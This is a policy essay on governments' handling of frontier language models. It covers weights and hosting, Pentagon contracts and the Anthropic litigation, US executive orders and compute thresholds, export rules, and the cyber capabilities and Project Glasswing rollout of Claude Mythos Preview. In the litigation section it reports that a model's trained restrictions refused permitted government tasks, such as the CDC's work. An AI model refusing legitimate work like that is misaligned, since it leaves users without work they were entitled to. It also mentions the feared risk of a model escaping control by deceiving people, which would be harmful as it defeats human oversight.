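# How governments treat large language models as strategic assets, and their ties to the companies that build them

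## Language models, states and the meaning of dual-use

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. This ability lets it answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Since 2023 governments have treated the most capable models, called frontier models, as strategic assets. They buy them for armed forces and intelligence services, test them in secret, restrict who may use them and try to keep rivals from getting them. The situation is unusual because private companies train nearly all frontier models. A government that wants one for its army, or wants to keep one from another army, usually has to deal with a developer that has many other customers and its own views on what the model should be used for.

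### Training and weights

A developer starts with an untrained network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During pre-training, the network makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples, and when a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the connections to make the next one slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The number of arithmetic operations it requires, such as 10^26, is the model's training compute. Officials often use this number as a rough gauge of how capable a model may be.

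Pre-training yields a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning turns it into a product. Developers train the model further on good answers in some field, or use a scoring process that rewards the outputs human raters prefer and penalises the rest. Fine-tuning needs less computing than pre-training but much more human labour. Developers can also train the model to refuse certain requests at this stage.

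A model's weights are the connection strengths that remain when training ends, and they are the thing for a state to watch because copying them costs almost nothing, while building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the largest reported models have stayed near one trillion parameters (roughly, weights) for three years, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish their figures. At a byte or two each, a trillion weights fit on a consumer hard drive. Anyone with that drive and enough chips can run the model and fine-tune it for uses its developer never intended.

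### Where the weights sit

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download these open-weight models, and nobody can recall them. A ministry with secrets to protect can run such a model on its own machines, so its questions never leave them and no foreign company can cut off its access. Its adversaries get the same benefits, and they can remove the developer's safeguards with some further fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones in late 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at only several months. If that is right, restricting a closed model delays others' access to similar capabilities by only months, which may still be worthwhile if defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities.

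Many frontier models are offered as a hosted service. The weights stay on the developer's computers, or a cloud company's, and users send requests over a network. The developer can monitor those requests, change the rules quickly and close accounts. A government with power over the developer can do the same indirectly, though less precisely. When the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company switched both models off for everybody. It had no way to check which users counted as US persons, according to *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional.

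Rivals can also copy much of a hosted model's capability without stealing its files. In a technique called distillation, a rival collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Imitation alone cannot make the weaker model better than the original, but it can close much of the gap in capability.

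An intelligence service reveals information with every question it sends to an ordinary hosted model. To avoid this, Microsoft offered US spy agencies a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in May 2024 that ran in an "air-gapped" cloud, meaning one with no connection to the internet. A Microsoft executive called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet, according to Fortune (2024). The United States classifies its secrets as confidential, secret or top secret, as the German broadcaster DW explains. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "impact level", with classified work starting at level 6. Other companies followed Microsoft, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

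An air gap does not determine who controls the model, though. Much of what the public knows about this comes from litigation between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the US Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that once Anthropic supplies a model to the department or its main contractor, the company cannot read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The weights do not change after delivery, so improving the model requires training a new one, which the department and the cloud companies test before it replaces the old one.

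OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement, also for classified work. OpenAI deploys its models only through the cloud, runs and updates its own filters there, and keeps employees with security clearances involved. This is the company's own account, and it has quoted only part of the contract. If the account is accurate, two developers have very different amounts of control over models that do similar jobs for the same department.

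### Where a developer can limit use

A developer that wants to prevent certain uses of a model can change its training, add filters around it, or restrict those uses in the contract.

Behaviour trained into a model stays in its weights, even when the model runs on an air-gapped network. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described how Anthropic restricts its Claude models. The company has disabled them for specific tasks such as making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it also trains them to follow a written "constitution" of general principles. The court noted that restrictions encoded in Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health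 agency, ran into refusals while using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic then worked with its partners to get the agency a suitable set-up. Such restrictions can therefore bind a government customer even when the developer has no access to the model, and they can block customers they were not meant to stop.

Filters are separate software that checks a model's inputs and outputs. A developer can tune them for one customer without retraining the model, but someone has to be able to run them. Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security users, keeps only a small part of the commercial filtering system. Its monitor gives prompts a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

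Contract terms can draw distinctions that most filters cannot, such as between spying on foreigners and spying on one's own citizens. As of January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Such terms are hard to enforce, however. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the policy as a purely contractual limit, and said Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see whether the Pentagon was complying. The Pentagon's preferred clause, "any lawful use", removes such limits and leaves only the law. OpenAI's agreement starts with nearly the same phrase but adds restrictions, several of which refer to existing law and department policy.

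Sellers attach conditions of use to many products, which is generally legal but more contentious when the buyer is a state. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls this "reverse regulation", in which a private firm sets terms for public institutions on basic questions of privacy and national security. It argues that the law should settle these questions. However, the law may not yet cover what the models make possible, which was part of Anthropic's case for keeping its restrictions on surveillance.

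### The two senses of dual-use

Writers on large language models use "dual-use" in two senses. The older comes from export control, where a dual-use good has both civilian and military applications, such as a machine tool that can shape car parts or missile parts. In computer security, the word more often means that the same skill serves defence and attack. Finding a software flaw is the first step towards either repairing it or breaking in, which is why that skill lay behind the alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and then Executive Order 14409 in 2026.

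The distinction between civilian and military uses does not match the distinction between defensive and offensive ones. A hospital and an army that repair their own servers are both defending themselves, but one is civilian and the other military. A gang that extorts money from the hospital is also civilian, but it is attacking. A rule that keeps a model away from foreign armies does not stop the gang, and a rule against attack skills may well restrict the hospital's security staff.

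Both problems show up in an ordinary task. Suppose an intelligence analyst has ten thousand intercepted messages in a language she does not read. She asks a language model to translate each one, summarize it in one line, and flag any that mention a shipment. Intelligence agencies are eager for this kind of help because the volume of classified material keeps growing. The CIA's Sheetal Patel, quoted in The Stack's *Microsoft released an air-gapped LLM for spies*, said, "There is a race to get generative AI onto intelligence data."

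A relief agency could do the same with messages from flood victims, or a retailer with complaints from customers abroad. The model would perform the same operations with the same weights, which contain no component for espionage. The analyst's job is an intelligence operation because of where the messages came from and who reads the summaries. Whether it counts as defence or attack depends on what people then do with the information, since the flagged shipment might lead to a warning for a port or to an air strike.

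A general-purpose language model is harder for a customs officer to classify as military or civilian than a gun or a tractor, because its use depends on the text that somebody types in. An army can use a tractor to tow a howitzer, but the design of a tractor or a gun still determines most of what people will do with it, and the officer can see that design by inspecting the machine.

Developers can sort models by purpose to some extent. They make special versions, such as Claude Gov, and can remove narrow areas of dangerous knowledge. Filtering harmful material out of the training data can be ten times as effective at preventing later malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though it may also remove some useful ability. Filtering might work for the recipe of a nerve agent, but it can't work for translating and summarising,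 since a model without those skills would be of no use to the retailer either. Governments that want to control general skills therefore tend to sort by who the user is, how much computing went into the training, or how well the model does on a test, rather than by the model's purpose.

### Four roles for a state

A state can be a **customer**, as the Pentagon is of the companies that supply its classified networks. A customer may refuse to buy, and a large one can press for better terms, but it chooses among products that companies designed mainly for other customers.

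The state acts as a **gatekeeper** when it decides who else gets the model. The US Commerce Department did this in 2026 when it required licences for foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It then waived the requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Export law has long covered software, but it is hard to apply to a hosted model because, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains, the technology stays in one place while people everywhere can use its capabilities.

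A government acting as **protector** guards a developer against theft and foreign rivals. In October 2024 the national security adviser announced that the Biden administration had ranked threats to the American AI sector as a top-tier intelligence priority and told agencies to give developers timely warnings (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). There is a reasonable case for such help, because companies lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold, and their data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. However, as of December 2025 no theft of a closed model's weights had been publicly confirmed. That may be because security is good, or because thefts have gone unnoticed or undisclosed.

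Finally, a state can be a **builder** and train a model itself, or substantially retrain somebody else's. The public record is thinnest for this role. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 87 came from industry, one from academia, five from collaborations between the two, and two from sources marked "other". Government has no category of its own, so a ministry's model would presumably be listed under "other". The count is a hand-picked selection of known models, so it would not include a secret one.

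These roles can conflict. When a state acts as gatekeeper and blocks foreigners from using a model, it also shrinks the developer's market, which reduces the income that pays for the next model the state hopes to buy.

### Why companies lead

Cost, the usual explanation, is part of why governments rent language models instead of building their own. Sullivan remarked that taxpayers were lucky not to carry the full cost of training. A large state could afford the hundreds of millions of dollars required, but most agencies would not spend that much on a single program when they can rent one. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, around the low end of the cost of building one leading system from scratch.

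Companies also have the specialised staff and can pay them far more than civil-service scales allow. Revenue from the public may matter most. The same base model can serve students, law firms and armies, so each customer bears only a fraction of the cost, and their fees help finance the next one. Ordinary users also provide feedback that developers use to improve their products. A model that a state built only for classified work would have few users and no outside customers to share the cost.

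Unlike large language models, the first atomic bomb was a government project, which the US paid for, ran through the army and kept secret from the start, with private firms working as contractors. Three days before he left office, Sullivan again said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI, unlike atomic weapons, space flight or the internet, was developing outside government and its system of security clearances. He has since gone further, saying in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* that government "really had very little to do with" the technology. This is true of the models themselves but slightly overstates the case for AI as a whole, since by his own 2024 account the Defense Department and other agencies funded a large share of AI research in the twentieth century. Civilian nuclear power stations followed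 the bomb by about a decade, whereas the public had been using ChatGPT for some eighteen months when US intelligence agencies got their air-gapped GPT-4.

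## The first legal definitions, 2023 to 2025

US law first treated large language models as a security matter in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it. Much of this order dealt with other subjects, such as workers' rights and privacy, but it also defined the "dual-use foundation model" and required companies to tell the government about such models.

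### The definition, clause by clause

Section 3(k) of the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) contains the definition, and a model had to meet every part of it to qualify.

- "Trained on broad data" left out programs built for one job, such as reading chest X-rays.
- "Generally uses self-supervision" refers to training in which the data supply their own answers. A model guessing the next word of a sentence can check its guess against the sentence, so nobody has to label anything.
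- "At least tens of billions of parameters" set a minimum size. It is the only number in the definition.
- "Applicable across a wide range of contexts" meant that the model had to be general-purpose.
- Finally, the model had to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it would.

The first four clauses fit most large chatbots, so whether a model met the definition depended almost entirely on the last. The drafters gave three examples of what they feared: a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; one that enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and one that escapes human control by deceiving people. The words "such as" before these examples meant that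 other dangers could also count.

A closing sentence added that a model met the definition even if its developer had built in safeguards against these uses, so a company could not avoid the category by training its model to refuse. That seems right for a model whose weights might leak, since anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. But at this stage the definition also treated a model with good safeguards the same as one with none.

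The definition came with no test for whether a model met it. "Substantially", "easily" and "high levels of performance" are matters of judgement, and a developer could hardly assess them before the model existed. The same order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, 270 days to write guidelines on testing for such dangers.

The order also called for using one of the three feared skills for defense. Section 4.3 required the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run, within 180 days, pilot projects that used AI, "such as large-language models", to find and fix flaws in government software.

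### What companies had to report

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law best known for letting the government put its orders ahead of a factory's other customers. Section 4.2 of the order invoked the act to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence (Federal Register, 2023). This was something of a stretch for a law about industrial supply, but the order used it only to obtain information. The section did not let the government stop a company from training or releasing a model.

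The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports to the government from any company that was developing a "potential" dual-use foundation model or had shown that it intended to. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, say who owned and held the weights, and explain how they protected the training and the weights from intruders. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until NIST's guidance was ready, these had to include any tests the company had run on whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The section did not require anyone to publish the reports.

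By using the word "potential", the drafters got around the lack of a test. They told Commerce to work with the defence, energy, diplomatic and intelligence chiefs to set technical conditions for reporting, and to keep them up to date. Until Commerce set these conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

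Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if the machines were in one data centre, had fast links and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Real training runs are well below the theoretical maximum speed, so a month is more realistic. Under separate emergency powers, the order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large models on their machines.

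### Working out the threshold

A developer can estimate its training compute before it switches on a single chip, with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model reads in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more.

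Take a model with 400 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold, so its developer would have had nothing to report under it. To cross the threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens, or keep the 15 trillion and build a model with 1.1 trillion parameters. A model with 20 billion parameters, near the bottom of the size range in the definition, would need more than 800 trillion tokens. The compute threshold therefore already excluded almost every model that the minimum size excluded.

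Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses an eighth of them at a time would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens, even though it is two and a half times as large as the first model.

### The October 2024 memorandum

Executive Order 14110 had also called for a separate plan for the military and intelligence agencies. Biden issued it on 24 October 2024 as the *National Security Memorandum on AI*. Its opening section warns that the United States could lose ground to competitors if the government is slow to use AI. China was a large part of the motive, as Hanna Dohmen noted in *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of reactions from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

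The memorandum's provisions on adoption mostly required agencies to remove obstacles. The Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. The group had to recommend changes to the purchasing rules, partly so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete. Agencies also had to speed up the approval of AI for national security systems and consider large-scale AI when planning new computing facilities. The Pentagon had 150 days to study whether it could develop and share AI with allies.

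Testing, unlike the reports, was voluntary for developers. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), their main contact in government. The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before release, checking whether they could assist with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, among other things. Classified testing went to agencies that handle classified information. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects government systems, had 120 days to build a capacity for rapid classified tests of how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department, which looks after the nuclear arsenal, had the same deadline to build a capacity to test for nuclear and radiological risks.

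These tests also raise a dual-use problem, because checking whether a model can help design a weapon looks a lot like weapons research. For chemical and biological tests, the memorandum required officials to plan safeguards so that nobody would mistake the work for an offensive programme.

Sullivan announced that protecting American developers from foreign spies had become a top-tier intelligence priority. Intelligence officials had to list the most likely ways a foreign actor could disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. The committee that reviews foreign investments had to consider whether a deal would expose a company's training methods. The government put its plans for countering adversaries' use of AI in a classified annex.

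The memorandum also dropped the fixed number in defining frontier models. ITPro's *Three things you need to know about the US National Security Memorandum* quotes the definition as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance", measured by widely accepted public benchmarks. This definition stays current as the technology improves, but a company can't calculate in advance whether its next model will meet it.

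### The January 2025 rule on model weights

The number appeared again in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule that took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but the bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, also added an entry to its control list, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models.

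It chose weights, which are expensive to produce but easy to copy, because the other ingredients of a model are harder to keep secret. Developers often publish a model's basic design, or rivals can work it out.

The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). Sending these weights to any country required a licence. The summary *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing* explains that officials would refuse licences by default, except for the United States and 18 friendly destinations, where they would grant them by default.

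The exemptions were wide. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes one that let companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries send weights anywhere not under an arms embargo. Open-weight models were exempt, as was any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if its training had passed 10^26 operations. Restricting a model made little sense when a better one was free to download, but this exemption meant that the controls on each closed model would end once a better open-weight model was released. If open models trail closed ones by less than a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates, that would have happened within about a year.

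The bureau also did not restrict hosted access. Customers abroad could still use even the most capable American models over a network, provided that the weights stayed somewhere secure. The Commerce Department took a very different approach in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

### Revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. He did so in Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", which cancelled a list of earlier measures (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). His administration objected that Biden's policies held back American innovation. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which directed officials to review everything that agencies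 had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). That would include the memorandum, although AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, marks only Executive Order 14110 as defunct.

The export rule lasted a few months longer, but companies never had to comply with it. Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. It promised to issue a replacement later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation with burdensome requirements and that it treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class. The second complaint was about the limits on chips, and the department did not argue in either complaint that the weights of a frontier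 model were safe to export.

### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that the US Commerce Department considered training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. The main advantage of using compute is that a company knows roughly how much it will need before training starts, so a government can ask questions while there is still time to secure the weights or plan tests. Measuring compute also doesn't depend on the skill of testers. A high threshold exempts universities and small firms, which could not afford enough compute to cross it.

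The proxy needs to be more accurate when the consequences are more serious. Under the 2023 order, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold had to do some paperwork. Under the 2025 rule, the same threshold could lead to a refused licence, which is a serious consequence to base on a rough guess.

Compute is a rough measure of what a model can do, because it reflects how much work went into training the model and not what the model learned. A fairly small model trained on the right data might be dangerous in biology, so the 2023 order set the threshold for biological models a thousand times lower. Distillation causes a similar problem, because it can make a model capable with little training of its own.

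The more serious objection is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. So three years after Biden's order, a leading developer could release some of the world's most capable models without reaching the threshold it had set to identify such models.

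In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Citing a clarification on Twitter, the user added that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as pre-training, which rules out the easy explanation that it counts only pre-training.

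Still, Kaplan wrote "most", and another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. These models matter most here, given the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview. If they did use more than 10^26, the old threshold would have missed many capable models but still caught the most worrying ones.

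The threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover them for long. Nesov guesses that training Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods discovered since then make training about three times as efficient. If this outsider's estimates are right, a developer could now match Fable 5 with about 10^26 operations, which is right at the threshold. A government could lower the threshold every year or so, and the 2023 order required Commerce to update its conditions regularly. But each cut would cover more developers, most of them with harmless models, and would weaken the argument that the rule spares small firms.

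Kaplan's article is mainly about a different measure, pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. It reflects a model's ability more closely than a count of operations does, but it misses what the model later learns through reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach it to write code and solve scientific problems. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 instead relies on tests of what a model can do in cyber operations. These tests measure the danger more directly, but they can't be run until the model exists.

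## Claude Mythos Preview and Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration took up testing of this kind largely because of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them, and Anthropic declined to release it to the public. Eight weeks after the announcement, President Trump, who had cancelled Biden's reporting duty, signed an order meant to give the government an early look at such models.

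### What Anthropic disclosed

In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that a few weeks of searching with the model had turned up thousands of "zero-day" flaws, meaning flaws unknown to a program's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company described a few that maintainers had already patched. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model linked several flaws together to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account.

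Anthropic attributes these hacking skills to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. If that is right, training a model to program very well also makes it a capable hacking tool, and other developers would soon have models with similar skills.

Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026), a technical account of the testing, that it withheld the model because the abilities that help defenders could also speed up attacks if everyone had access to them. Its formal safety policy did not require it to do so, and the company rated the catastrophic risks that the policy covers, such as biological weapons, as low. So the decision was Anthropic's own, though it was already discussing the model's cyber abilities with US officials. In May it added that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

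Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that could use it to repair important software. Eleven joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others got access. They had hosted access only and could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which often depends on volunteers.

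Monitoring software checked for prohibited work such as building computer worms, risky work such as writing exploits, and ordinary searches for software flaws. It blocked none of them, because the partners needed to work without restrictions. Anthropic relied on choosing its users carefully instead of restricting what they could ask. The think tank IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, calls this differential access and urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk. OpenAI was about to limit access to a model of its own in much the same way, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

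### Test results

Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions that Anthropic usually uses as a test, had become too easy to be useful. Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles the company ran, on every one of ten attempts. The table compares it on harder tests with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time. The CyberGym scores come from the system card, and the ExploitBench and ExploitGym scores come from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by an Anthropic team (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran The Last Ones and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

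| Test | What the model had to do | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws from general descriptions, with one try at each | 83% | 67% |
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome | Full attack on 21 | Full attack on none |
| ExploitGym | Break in through a given flaw within two hours, for 898 patched flaws | 157 | 15 |
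| The Last Ones | Take over a simulated company network in 32 steps | 22 steps on average; all 32 in three of ten attempts | 16 steps on average |

The improvement is moderate on CyberGym, which requires only proof that a flaw exists, and much larger on the tests that require a working attack. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, but the test's creators, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, verified the results. A "full" attack on ExploitBench meant running any code the attacker chose inside V8, roughly like taking over one browser tab and not the whole computer. The ExploitGym runs had some common defences switched off.

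Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 50 groups of crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser. The model had five tries at each group to turn a crash into a program that could copy a secret file. The test left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally contains a break-in. Almost every success used the same two flaws, which the model picked out whichever group of crashes it started from. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. It could exploit four flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably.

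The AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview, which succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulation closer to a real break-in, in which the attacker has to move from machine to machine until it controls the network. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. The model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so its score probably understates its ability. It failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, getting stuck in the ordinary IT part. Anthropic says the model had solved that simulation too by late May.

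Neither simulation had staff watching for intruders, and neither penalised the model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. It could not say whether the model would get through good defences.

### Why the order of access matters

A software flaw is a place where a program does something its developers did not intend, such as writing a long message into a space meant for a short one. Someone who finds a flaw learns where it is, what input triggers it and what happens next. The maintainer, the person or team that looks after the program, needs this information to write and test a patch, and an attacker needs it to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break into a system.

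Cheng and colleagues were most concerned that Mythos Preview could write exploits, which usually takes more work than finding the flaws. But exploits also help defenders. A maintainer with a hundred reports to deal with can use working exploits to identify the dangerous flaws. It is therefore hard to train a model that can defend but not attack, and governments and developers have more influence over who gets the skill first than over how it can be used.

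Suppose a flaw in a remote-access program leaves a thousand water companies open to intruders. If only defenders have a model that can find the flaw, they might find it in April, the maintainer might patch it within two weeks, and most of the companies might install the patch by July. An attacker who gets an equally good model in July will find few companies left to attack. But if the attacker also gets the model in April, each company is exposed until it installs the patch, and the attacker needs to break into only one.

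Publishing a patch is risky because it shows attackers where the flaw was. ExploitBench reproduces this situation by giving the model the vulnerable program and its patch and requiring it to write the attack. By convention, people who find flaws keep the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, so users have time to update.

In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its next Mythos model, a few weeks later. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, also expects the head start to be short. In his and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, he notes that researchers have reproduced similar reasoning about flaws with open-weight models. He adds that ransomware gangs may keep buying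 stolen passwords because that is cheaper than developing new exploits with AI.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws. Anthropic's second post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported the first results on 22 May. Anthropic's partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

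Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated as serious. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. It was still early in the 90-day period, but Anthropic also acknowledged that it was adding to the workload of maintainers who already had too much to do, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

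The gap between findings and fixes was still wide in November. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger for *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had 37,966 findings, but only 7,349 were in the ledger, and 2,073 of those were duplicates or withdrawn. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that 217 of the remaining entries were marked as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report 193. Over the previous two months, the ledger had gained 4,613 entries and 15 fixes.

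But the figure of 217 is too low. In *Glasswing*, the German writer Patrick Cornelißen (2026) compared the review with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to the report. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products, which may be the larger part of the project's achievement. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities. Still, the 629 patched flaws are only about one in eight of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects.

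Some of the reports were also poor. The maintainer of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, received 45 from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed or published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still awaiting a verdict. Garrity's earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, covered flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic also sends unchecked findings to maintainers who ask for them, which gets reports out faster but leaves the maintainers to do the checking. It had sent 1,129 of these by late May and nearly 5,000 by early October, when it launched a scanner that maintainers can ask it to run on their projects.

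VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. The low number is weak evidence either way, because it would also be low if the project had succeeded in its aim of getting flaws patched before attackers used them.

Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). This would put more pressure on maintainers to act, but it would also expose users of any program whose maintainers could not keep up.

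### How Washington responded

By early May the White House was reconsidering its opposition to AI safety measures. The Office of the National Cyber Director had met twice with companies and trade groups about Mythos Preview and similar models. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Around the same time, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations access to the preview, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power to serve both them and the government. Officials were trying to influence who got the model before they had a formal process for deciding. Anthropic did expand Project Glasswing in early June, Davison reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*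 (2026).

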